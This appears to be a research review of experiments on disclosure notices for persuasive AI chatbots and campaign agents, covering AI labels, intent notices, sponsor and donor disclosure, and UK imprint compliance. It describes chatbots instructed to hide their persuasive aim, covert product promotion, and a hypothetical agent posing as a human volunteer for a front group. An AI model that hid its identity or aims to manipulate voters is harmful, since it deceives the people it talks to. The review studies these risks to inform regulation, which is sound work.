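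Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted the vote by about one percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The hidden effect was small partly because four in ten people never saw the topic mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts to the site. But the message also had little effect on those who received it. Adjusting for exposure raised the estimate only to 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose usual topics gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue moved no further than the rest. Passing mentions may simply be weak, since people read a median of 54 words about the topic per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The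 hidden-persuasion group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

This is reassuring about companies that might quietly slant their assistants, at least if they do so only through the model's instructions, but less so about campaign agents, which bring up politics themselves. The 21-point result is the closer comparison for a voter who replies and keeps talking, even though the researchers paid for that conversation too. Settling the question would require an experiment that follows voters whom a real campaign's agent had contacted at random, and none of these experiments did that.

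A notice could make voters more sceptical of what the agent says, or it could make them stop replying. Forced-exposure experiments, which pay people to finish the chat, can measure only the scepticism. If half the people who would have had a long conversation left on reading "I'm an AI", the notice would halve the agent's influence even if the agent remained just as persuasive to those who stayed.

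## Experiments on telling people the speaker is an AI or has been told to persuade

Among people who stay in the conversation, those told that they are talking to an AI usually change their views about as much as those told nothing. Those who stay after being told that the AI has been instructed to persuade them change their views roughly half as much.

### Labels on written arguments

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a short argument about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, and the researchers corrected its factual errors by hand. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing.

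The arguments moved readers by 9.74 scale points on average. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, but neither label significantly changed how far readers moved, how accurate they thought the argument was or whether they would share it. Readers who saw the AI label and readers who saw no label differed by 0.11 points in how far they moved, and the data are consistent with a true difference of up to about two points in either direction. An AI label might therefore remove as much as a fifth of an argument's effect, but probably not more.

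The label called the AI an expert, which a legal notice would not do, so a plainer label might have made the argument less persuasive. Older readers also changed their views by about three points less when the label credited an AI than when it credited a human expert. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), the research team's policy brief, concludes that labels may improve transparency but need to be combined with other safeguards, such as media literacy education.

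*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which labeling corrections of health misinformation "AI-written" made them less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect.

### Taking the machine for a person

When Gallegos and colleagues showed readers an argument without a label, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. A voter who gets a friendly text from a campaign may be more inclined to assume a person wrote it. If an AI wrote the text, a notice would correct that belief, so the useful comparison is between people who think they are talking to a person and people who know they are talking to an AI.

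Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, studied 955 people who held a conspiracy theory or some other belief that most experts reject. Each exchanged two rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which tried to talk them out of the belief. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups.

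*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Some participants knew they were debating a chatbot, while others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points among those who knew it was a chatbot and 13 among those who thought it was a person. The researchers had expected a larger drop with the AI label because they thought people would feel less judged by a machine, but participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human.

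Both experiments have weaknesses that could bias their results in opposite directions. Boissin and colleagues kept everyone in the analysis, although 21% of those who had supposedly met an expert suspected an AI and only 45% clearly described a human, which would hide some of any real difference. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so they compared a more trusting group with everyone who got the AI label. In their check, the people they removed differed significantly from the rest only in gender.

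Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source on matters that affect them personally, such as health, and that the public has grown warier of AI. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises an earlier meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. On average, AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, though AI had less effect on what people said they intended to do.

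If voters mistake a campaign's AI agent for a person, telling them it is an AI might therefore leave its influence unchanged or cut it by nearly half. Neither conversation experiment concerned a candidate or took place by text message, so it is hard to say which result is closer to what would happen in a campaign.

### One chatbot with three levels of notice

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a notice that the speaker is an AI with a notice that it is trying to persuade. They recruited 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's duty on AI providers took effect. Each participant rated a policy, chatted with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The chatbot was GPT-5.6 Terra, with the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, which forbid it to reveal that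 its goal is to persuade. Participants had to complete at least two rounds of messages and could continue to six.

One group saw a plain chat window. The AI-label group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was a chatbot, not a person. Banners above and below the messages repeated this throughout the chat.

The intent group saw the same card with more text, beginning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The card gave the position the chatbot would argue for, said that the chatbot would use facts and expert opinions, and quoted its instructions. It also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed not to mention that it was trying to persuade. Both groups had to keep their card on screen for at least ten seconds. The chatbot's server had no record of who had seen which card, so the chatbot could not adapt its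 arguments to the card.

| | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy (scale points) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Awareness of persuasion (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Wrote an explicit disagreement in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The shifts are before-and-after changes and everyone had a conversation, so part of each shift may come from people answering the same questions twice. That part should be about the same in every group, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the shifts themselves.

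The gap between 12.6 and 13.1 shrinks to 0.06 points once the researchers adjust for people's starting opinions. This does not show that the label has no effect, because a small experiment can easily miss a real one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. Before collecting any data, they set that threshold at 3.7 points in either direction.

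The 90% confidence interval for the label's effect ran from a reduction of 2.0 points to an increase of 2.1, well within the limits of 3.7 points. Those limits were generous, at more than a quarter of the chatbot's effect, but the interval suggests that the label probably removed no more than about a sixth of that effect.

The most likely reason is that the label gave people no new information. Nearly everyone in every group knew they had talked to an AI, including those who saw no notice, 29.5% of whom falsely remembered seeing an AI label. Inattention cannot explain the result, since 97.8% of the AI-label group recalled their label correctly.

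An AI is easy to recognise in a chat window on a survey site that produces polished paragraphs of statistics, but harder to recognise in a text message. The woman in Cleveland who spoke to NPR had no idea who was texting her. The result therefore applies best to a chatbot on a campaign's own website. Ballot and colleagues' finding is a reason to think that an AI notice could still have some effect when agents text voters.

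### Why the intent notice worked

Friestad and Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model in 1994. Persuasion knowledge is a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and of the tactics being used. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises the model this way: people reinterpret an attempt to influence them once they recognise the tactic behind it. An AI label identifies the speaker but gives no reason to suspect a tactic.

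The British results fit this explanation. The intent notice raised people's awareness of persuasion by 0.7 on a seven-point scale compared with the AI label alone, which did not raise it. People who saw the notice also reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads, and about twice as many wrote an explicit disagreement. Anger stayed low in every group, so people seem to have resisted by thinking of objections, not by taking offence. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured all these reactions except the written disagreements after asking for people's final opinions, so they cannot show that the greater awareness caused the smaller shift.

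People without a notice already scored 4.6 out of 7 on awareness, above the midpoint. Many of them had evidently noticed the persuasion themselves, but it still worked on them. The timing of the notice may matter more than the information in it, because someone who knows the chatbot's aim before the first message can be sceptical from the start.

Psychologists studied forewarning, meaning a warning before a persuasive message arrives, long before AI chatbots existed. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites work by Petty and Cacioppo (1979) and Benoit (1998) showing that alerting people to a message's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive and makes people less willing to engage.

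In the British experiment, the intent notice halved the shift, even though a chatbot can answer each objection and so might overcome a warning better than a leaflet could. The chatbot also had slightly more chances to answer objections, since people who had seen the notice wrote an average of 3.4 messages, against 3.0 in the group without a notice.

### What the halving depends on

The intent notice disclosed the chatbot's aim, its method and the instruction to hide the aim, and the experiment measured only their combined effect. A campaign that had to publish its instructions would delete the one about hiding its aim. Voters would then see a notice without what may be its most alarming sentence, and the effect might be smaller.

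*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with a chatbot that usually argued against their opinion. Some first read a 57-word warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The warning did not say that this chatbot was trying to do either. On its own, it reduced the shift in participants' opinions by about 46%.

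In the second experiment, one group also learned which answer the chatbot had been told to persuade them of. This fuller warning reduced the shift by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. Naming the answer therefore added little or nothing, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. The estimate for the general warning in this experiment ranges from no reduction to a 6.5-point reduction.

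If a general warning works nearly as well as an intent notice, it has a practical advantage, because a regulator could write it once and nobody would have to trust a campaign to describe its own aims honestly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that an intent notice can mislead because it depends on what the campaign reports, and they argue that such notices should be binding and open to audit.

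The wording of a general warning seems to matter. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the idea that tax cuts always pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning, which added details about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, reduced the correction by 28%. A neutral warning that AI can be biased despite its designers' efforts had significantly less effect than the partisan ones.

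Orchinik and Rand also named no party in their warning, but they mentioned motives and manipulation, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's neutral version described flaws that AI companies try to correct. People may resist more when they suspect a motive than when they expect honest mistakes. If so, the common notice that a chatbot "may make mistakes" is unlikely to protect voters from a campaign's AI agent.

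The choice of topics also limits the British result. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose their 60 policies from those on which Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots had been unusually persuasive, because a notice can only reduce a shift in opinion if there is one. The notice cut the shift by 7.6 points for the more persuadable half of the list and by 6.2 points for the less persuadable half. But even the least persuadable policy on the list came from roughly the top third of the original pool, and none of the conversations was about a candidate.

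A notice that an AI agent is trying to persuade people may have less effect when the agent has already named a candidate as its sponsor. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research on sponsored Facebook posts to argue that disclosure does little when the intent is already obvious.

The notices in these experiments were also longer than a campaign would want to send. Orchinik and Rand's general warning would fill more than two 160-character texts, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card was longer still. Even after being made to spend ten seconds reading, only 79.1% of the intent group later recalled the disclosure correctly. The researchers estimate that the notice reduced the shift by about 8.6 points among people who took it in, compared with 6.7 points in the same analysis among everyone who saw it. None of these experiments tested a single sentence such as "I've been told to persuade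 you to vote for Dana Reyes", which fits in a text but which voters could easily skim past.

### Where warnings did less

A clear warning does not always reduce an AI's influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked regular e-book readers to choose a book with help from a chatbot instructed to promote a fifth of the catalogue. Without any notice, 61.2% chose a promoted book, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Among participants who were told beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and who saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% chose one. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

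People choosing a free book have no opinion to defend, and they may not mind a recommendation from someone with a stake in their choice. Many also seem not to have understood the warning. Participants' average score for identifying the promoted books afterwards was only 35%, even with the labels on screen. An undecided voter who knows little about the candidates in a council election may be more like the people choosing books than like someone arguing about immigration.

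*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar failure with chatbots that flatter and agree with their users. Detailed labels changed what people thought of the AI, but not how much its advice swayed them. One explanation in the paper is that flattery works by making people feel understood, which a label does not change. Another is that people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them personally.

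The British chatbot relied on facts and evidence, and people can look for flaws in an argument once they know its purpose. An agent that sympathised with Sam about working nights might depend more on rapport, so an intent notice might have less effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested only one style of persuasion and say that others may produce different results.

### Labels and the truth of what the AI says

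A notice can also make people believe true claims less and false claims more. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease, half true and half false, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Some carried a red label saying that the content had been detected as AI-generated. The label lowered the credibility of the true posts by about 0.2 on a five-point scale and raised that of the false ones.

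The AI label made people worse at telling true posts from false ones. Lin and Zhang suggest that readers think of machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more believable, and as cold, which makes careful explanations less believable. A simpler explanation may be that the label made readers less sure of their own judgement. That would pull scores for both kinds of post towards the middle of the scale, because Lin and Zhang had chosen true posts that scored above 3.5 for credibility in a trial and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5.

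*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested different label wordings on 7,579 Americans, using misleading AI images that had circulated on social media. Every label made people less likely to believe what the image implied. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and a "manipulated" label by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead reduced belief by 0.34. But the plain AI label barely affected whether people said they would share or like the post.

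These results conflict less with the chatbot experiments than they appear to. A picture of an arrest is evidence that the arrest happened, and learning that an AI made the picture removes that evidence, but learning that an AI wrote an argument about bus fares gives people little information about whether the fares it quotes are right. A voice agent that played an invented recording of a candidate would be more like the picture, so an AI label might matter a great deal in that case.

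Lin and Zhang asked whether posts were credible, while changes of opinion were measured by Gallegos and colleagues, who point out that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily match how persuasive it is. In the literature that *Sensed but Not Told* reviews, disclosure likewise changes what people think of AI content more often than what they choose or share.

An intent notice also makes an agent less persuasive when it is telling the truth. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists. Among people who had strongly held a misconception, 34.4% of those without a warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest partisan warning. A health department's chatbot encouraging vaccination would also be less persuasive if it had to carry an intent notice.

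Ideally, a notice on a campaign's AI agent would make voters more sceptical of the agent's false claims than of its true ones. None of these experiments tested whether a notice does this in a political conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured support for a policy, which can fall because people have spotted errors or because they have stopped trusting everything the chatbot tells them.

### Leaving the conversation, and getting used to the notice

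There is a little evidence on whether a notice makes people leave. In the British experiment, 15 of the 1,025 people who reached a card quit before the chat began, five in the AI-label group and ten in the intent group. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% of people without a warning dropped out after being assigned to a group, compared with 10.3% of those given the general warning and 11.6% of those given the one that also named the direction. These differences are small enough to be chance. Payment also gave participants a reason to stay.

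Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign approaching them for a conversation. Describing the approach as coming from an AI instead of a human had no clear effect on people's willingness to take part in the conversation in either country. Describing it as an attempt to persuade, and not just to inform, made people in Britain less willing but had no clear effect in the United States. Because the conversation was imagined, the answers are only a rough guide to whether people would reply to a real campaign.

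At the American rate in Lin and colleagues' experiment, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would gain perhaps 10 to 40 votes. If an intent notice reduced votes gained in the same proportion as opinion change, that would fall to between 5 and 20, even if no one left on reading the notice. If a fifth of the voters who would have talked at length did leave, the campaign would gain only 4 to 16.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may also weaken as people get used to the notice. Their participants saw the card once, and it was probably the first of its kind they had seen. A voter in a close race might see a similar notice from a dozen campaigns in a month and stop reading it.

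After several conversations with campaign agents, voters might instead learn to recognise one without any help, just as nearly everyone in the British experiment recognised an AI. The notice would then add little. In both cases an experiment would find that the notice had stopped working, but only in the first case would voters be as easy to persuade as before. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need a group that had the same conversations without notices.

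Velez and colleagues paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week with a chatbot for eight weeks, which shows that a long experiment is feasible. A version with openly political conversations, in which some participants were told every time that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them and others never were, could measure how quickly the notice's effect fades.

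## Experiments on naming the sponsor, and how voters judge the campaign behind an AI

A campaign can usually satisfy a sponsorship law by naming an organisation that voters have never heard of. Experiments with ordinary adverts suggest that voters often respond better to an unfamiliar name than to the name of the party that benefits from the message.

### Party names and unfamiliar groups

Stafford, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Online political adverts*, showed British voters three real Facebook adverts, about climate change, sex education and shipbuilding. They changed the name and logo so that each advert seemed to come from Labour, the Conservatives or an unfamiliar group such as Atmospheric Rescue. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how interesting and trustworthy they found the advert, and whether they would click on it.

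After a trial run, the researchers registered their predictions and repeated the experiment with 404 Labour and Conservative supporters in late 2019. Compared with an advert that seemed to come from the opposing party, people trusted one from their own party 0.51 points more and one from the unfamiliar group 0.35 points more. They were also more interested in the group's advert than the opposing party's and more willing to click on it, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

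The shipbuilding advert was a real case of what Stafford and colleagues call clandestine campaigning. Its publisher, Keep Britain Afloat, has links to the trade union Unite and through it to Labour, though participants thought the Conservatives were the most likely source of such a message. In the trial run, Conservative supporters trusted the advert about as much under the name Keep Britain Afloat as under their own party's name, and less under Labour's. This does not fit one theory of communication, which predicts that people distrust sources they know nothing about.

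The next experiment put the unfamiliar group's name and logo at the top of every advert and varied only the imprint in the small print. This named Labour, the Conservatives, a group affiliated with one of them, or the unfamiliar group itself. The 1,108 participants gave similar ratings whether the imprint named their own party or the opposing one. The only significant difference was that they found an advert more interesting and trustworthy when the imprint named the unfamiliar group than when it named the opposing party.

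Stafford and colleagues suggest that people may learn which party is behind an advert from its logo, without reading the small-print imprint. The ratings differed slightly, so some participants must have read the imprint. A line of text below a chat window is like the imprint, while an agent that opens with "I'm texting for Reyes for Council" is more like the logo. If the aim is for voters to take the sponsor into account, the sponsor's name probably belongs in the opening message.

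People gave all these ratings right after seeing an advert. The ratings don't show whether anyone changed their opinion, or whether voters would become warier of unfamiliar groups once they knew about the tactic.

### Noticing a disclosure inside a chat

Many people miss a disclosure even when it is on their screen. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that worked product adverts into its answers, with a sponsorship notice modelled on the one in Google's search results. Of the participants shown the notice, 27 noticed it, four clicked on it for more information, and 29 did neither. The study was small and concerned shopping, but it suggests that nearly half of users could miss a notice in a familiar style. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's cards did much better, but they paused the chat for ten seconds, which a campaign would not choose to do.

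Users of the shopping chatbot could also ask it about the adverts, which readers of a leaflet cannot do. About 18 did, including one who asked whether it was advertising products to them. A voter who has missed the notice can likewise ask an agent who is paying for it, so requiring agents to answer truthfully could inform some of the people a notice does not reach, though only those who were already suspicious.

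### Naming the donors

American researchers have mostly studied attack adverts, which criticise an opposing candidate. In an experiment described in Washington Monthly's *Are attack ads by independent groups more effective* (2012), Brooks and Murov showed people the same attack with no named sponsor, with the opposing candidate as sponsor, or with an invented group called Citizens for a Better State Government as sponsor. People did not find the group's version more persuasive, but it helped the candidate it supported more because the candidate's own version caused a backlash. An outside group can therefore make the attack while the candidate it helps avoids the blame.

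Naming the group's donors can remove this advantage. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) also found that an unknown group's advert was more effective than a candidate's, but the two were equally effective when participants learned who had funded the group, either from the advert itself or from news reports. Groups with small donors did no better than groups with large ones. In a similar experiment by Dowling and Wichowsky, people became more supportive of the attacked candidate when they had information about the donors behind the attack, according to the abstract reproduced on Election Law Blog.

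*Reading the Fine Print*, a policy brief on another experiment, gives a likely reason. People generally found unknown groups credible and accepted their advice, and names like "Citizens for Safety" could deceive them. When the advert named a sponsor they did not find credible, a significant number rejected the argument.

An AI agent working for the Ward 4 Neighbours' Forum could benefit in the same way. Its sponsor disclosure would be accurate, and people who dislike Dana Reyes might trust it more than an agent working openly for her. If her campaign were paying for the Forum, disclosing this should remove much of the advantage. A British imprint does not have to include that funding, but the EU's label for paid political advertising must name whoever ultimately controls the sponsor.

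The donor experiments used invented groups and short adverts, so they are only a rough guide to conversations with an AI agent. In a chat, a voter could ask who the donors are and what they want, and the agent could give a reassuring answer.

### A chatbot that belongs to a bank

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested a sponsor notice on a chatbot, though the sponsor was a bank. Participants decided how much of an income to invest, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. For any given amount, one fund always paid more, but it was hard to identify. Before any growth, someone who invested 100 units per period kept 91.2 after fees in one fund and 89.2 in the other, yet the worse fund charged less for each purchase.

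A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini advised participants on choosing a fund. It was instructed to promote one of the funds, selected at random. One group was told only that it was an AI advisor. Another group learned that it belonged to their bank, and that their choice of fund would affect the bonus paid to the participant playing the bank. About 300 people saw each combination of chatbot and promoted fund.

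| | Chose the better fund |
|---|---|
| No advice | 63.7% |
| Neutral chatbot promoting the worse fund | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot promoting the worse fund | 35.2% |
| Neutral chatbot promoting the better fund | 87.2% |
| Bank's chatbot promoting the better fund | 90.0% |

The bank's chatbot was about as influential as the neutral one, whether it promoted the better fund or the worse one. When the chatbots promoted the worse fund, their effects differed by 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight points. The notice could therefore have removed up to about three tenths of the chatbot's 29-point effect, but almost certainly not half. Human advisers with a disclosed commission also steered people, though less effectively. When they promoted the worse fund, 48.8% of investors still chose the better one.

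Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent notice, by contrast, halved a chatbot's effect on policy opinions. One difference is that their notice stated which position the chatbot would argue for. Greubel and colleagues told investors that the bank had an interest in the choice, but not which fund would earn it the bonus. Investors therefore could not tell which fund to be sceptical of, since the bank might have been promoting the better one.

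This cannot be the whole explanation, because Orchinik and Rand's general warning didn't name a direction either and still reduced persuasion by nearly half. But that warning was about manipulation, while the bank notice mentioned only a bonus, and most customers already assume a bank makes money from their choices.

The kind of decision probably matters too. Without advice, more than a third of investors chose the worse fund, so many needed help, and none had any loyalty to the two fund providers, which were invented. The people choosing e-books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment also had no opinion to defend, and a warning had little effect on them.

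DiGiuseppe and Robison come closest to testing a partisan sponsor. They warned people that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party. The strongest warning led people to write longer and more argumentative replies, and a lighter one reduced persuasion by 23%, nearly as much as the strongest. Both warnings described a slant in the model, not a campaign paying for the conversation, and none of these experiments tested a chatbot that named a party or candidate as its sponsor. The results suggest that such a notice would most affect people who oppose the sponsor, and would have little effect on a voter asking about an obscure ballot measure, whose position is much like that of the investors.

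### What people think of the campaign

A notice can also change what voters think of whoever is behind the AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured this in their survey, which asked people to imagine that a campaign had contacted them, through either a human or an AI, to either inform or persuade them. Participants first named an issue that mattered to them, and the imagined campaign always took a different position from theirs.

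The table shows how much each change in the description altered people's answers, in points on a seven-point scale. An asterisk marks a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

| | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02* | −0.03* | −0.18* | −0.23 |
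| Acceptability of the approach | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| Wish to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Sense of a threat to their freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |

People were as willing to talk to the AI as to a human, but they thought less of the organisation that sent it. Willingness was already low, averaging 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain, so it had limited room to fall. The effects on acceptability and on views of the organisation were moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. A campaign that looked only at its reply rates would not see that people thought less of it.

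Persuasion and the use of AI seem to bother people for different reasons. An attempt to persuade made them feel much more strongly that someone was threatening their freedom to hold their own opinions. The use of AI had a smaller effect on that feeling, but it increased agreement with the statement "This kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate" more than persuasion did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that people consider a machine the wrong kind of speaker for political conversation. Their earlier research also found that people largely regard AI in campaign outreach as a breach of norms. In both countries, the penalty for using AI was larger among people who saw AI as risky.

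People thought less of an organisation for using AI even when it wasn't trying to persuade them. In Britain, the effect was larger when the organisation aimed only to inform. A charity that uses a chatbot to explain how to register to vote could therefore lose more goodwill by disclosing the AI than a party openly asking for votes, because people already think poorly of the party's approach.

The experiment probably overstates the penalty for many real campaigns. Participants cared strongly about the issue and the campaign always disagreed with them, whereas real campaigns often text their own sympathisers, who may be more forgiving. Participants also only imagined being approached, and their answers do not show that anyone would vote differently because of it.

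Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that after real chats, too, the intent notice made people think worse of the campaign, but the AI label alone did not. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, those who saw the intent notice rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale and supported stronger penalties against it, by 0.35 points. They also rated the chatbot five points colder on a 0 to 100 scale.

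This seems to conflict with the survey, where AI did damage the campaign's reputation. The likely reason is that nearly everyone in the real chats recognised the AI, including those who saw no label, so any penalty for using it would have applied to all the groups equally. The survey, by contrast, compared the AI with a human. If this explanation is right, a campaign loses goodwill when voters realise they are talking to a machine, and a label adds to that loss only if they would otherwise have taken it for a person. Voters are much more likely to make that mistake by text message than on a website.

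### The incentive to hide

If voters think worse of a campaign for using an AI agent, a disclosure duty exposes campaigns that comply to the full effect of that disapproval. Some will stop using agents, which a legislator may welcome. Others may keep using them and omit the notice, and whether they benefit depends on how likely voters are to find out and how harshly they would react.

None of the experiments measured how voters react to discovering that a campaign has concealed an AI agent, so the penalties in this example are invented. Suppose a campaign loses one unit of goodwill with every voter if it discloses the agent, and three units with each voter who discovers a hidden one. Hiding the agent then loses less goodwill unless more than a third of voters find out, which is a large share when each conversation is private and no regulator holds the transcripts. If the campaign lost ten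 units with each voter who found out, hiding would be better only if fewer than one in ten did.

Some evidence comes from a shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Participants chose between keeping their e-book and taking a dollar, then learned which books the chatbot had been promoting and chose again. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, both among people whose chatbot had promoted books secretly and among those who had read a warning and seen "Sponsored" labels throughout, so concealment brought no extra penalty. A news report about a candidate's secret AI agent would presumably do more damage than the researchers' explanation did, because opponents would repeat it.

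Voters who only suspect hidden persuasion may not react strongly either. In Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, hidden persuasion raised users' suspicion that the chatbot was trying to persuade them by only 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and lowered their willingness to keep using it by 0.14. These users trusted their chatbot as much as other users did, and sent about as many messages.

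Hiding the intention to persuade can also make an agent less persuasive, because it cannot push very hard while seeming neutral. When Salvi and colleagues instructed the chatbot to conceal that it was promoting certain books, the share of people choosing one fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, which halved the chatbot's effect compared with chance. The open warning and labels had reduced the share much less. Concealment did make the promotion harder to detect, as participants' average score for identifying the promoted books fell from 17.9% to 9.5%.

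Velez and colleagues' results show a similar trade-off. The openly persuasive conversation was far more effective than the hidden persuasion, but people rated it far more biased than a chat about an unrelated topic. The researchers argue that a company that wanted a large effect would have to make its assistant raise politics more often or argue harder, and that outsiders could then detect the change by comparing its answers to the same questions over time. Auditors could do this with a public assistant, but they would need access to do it with a campaign's private texting agent.

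A campaign avoids this trade-off if it hides only that the agent is an AI or who sponsors it. An agent that calls itself Maya, a volunteer for the Ward 4 Neighbours' Forum, can argue as forcefully for Dana Reyes as one that admits it is her campaign's AI. The experiments with adverts suggest that using the Forum's name would make Reyes's opponents more receptive, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey suggests that the sponsor would avoid the penalty for using AI if the agent passed as human. If voters discovered the AI, they might blame the Forum and not Reyes, much as Brooks and Murov's invented group protected the candidate from a backlash.

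Claiming to be human would break a law that requires an agent to disclose that it is an AI, but naming the Forum as the sponsor could be lawful. A rule that requires only the immediate sponsor's name therefore gives campaigns a reason to create groups like the Forum. The donor experiments suggest that requiring the names of the group's funders as well would weaken that incentive. However, this would also give campaigns more reason to omit the notice altogether.

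How much disclosure hurts a campaign also depends on what its rivals do. If every campaign in a race runs an AI agent and admits it, voters may think a little less of all of them, but none loses ground to another. A campaign that discloses while its rivals hide their agents is the only one hurt, so its willingness to comply probably depends on whether it expects the regulator to catch the others.

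## Records of compliance and enforcement

Regulators have much more experience with missing imprints on posts and adverts than with undeclared AI agents, so imprints are the best guide to how often a campaign that hides its AI agent would be caught. Counts of cases are hard to interpret because they depend both on how many campaigns broke the rule and on how many violations people noticed and reported. A regulator would have 30 cases if 300 campaigns left out an imprint and people reported one in ten, but also if only 60 did and people reported half. An audit avoids this problem because the researchers choose what to inspect, and there is a good one from Britain.

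### British campaigners in 2024

The July 2024 general election was the UK's first with digital imprints. Dommett and colleagues checked 298 accounts belonging to 22 national parties, 84 local parties, 134 candidates and 58 registered non-party groups. For each account, they looked for one Facebook advert and one post each on Facebook, X, TikTok and Instagram. They took the first item posted on 3 July, the day before polling, or the most recent one from that year if nothing was posted that day. Three people coded the resulting 1,140 items by hand and judged that 991 needed an imprint.

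Of those 991 items, 683 (68.9%) had an imprint and 308 had none. Only 56 (5.7%) met every requirement of the Electoral Commission's guidance as the researchers read it. The imprint had to be in the item itself, legible, and visible for more than five seconds without a click. Another 286 had a readable imprint one click away, which the law allows only if putting it in the item is not reasonably practicable.

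The researchers did not judge whether each of those 286 campaigners had a good reason for using a link, but they found fully compliant imprints on every platform, so a link was often avoidable. The share of items that complied ranges from 5.7% if no link was justified to 34.5% if every link was. The guidance doesn't define "legible" or say how many seconds are enough, so a court might be more lenient than the coders. The most reliable figure is the 31.1% of items with no imprint, because it doesn't depend on judgments about legibility.

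The faults varied by platform. In this table, the first column of figures gives shares of the items that needed an imprint, and the other columns give shares of the imprints the coders found.

| | Carried an imprint | Imprint was in the item itself | Imprint was illegible | Visible for under five seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook adverts | 85.5% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 19.1% |
| Facebook posts | 69.4% | 37.7% | 37.2% | 9.8% |
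| X posts | 72.8% | 29.0% | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| TikTok posts | 59.9% | 64.8% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| Instagram posts | 57.1% | 49.6% | 34.1% | 16.3% |

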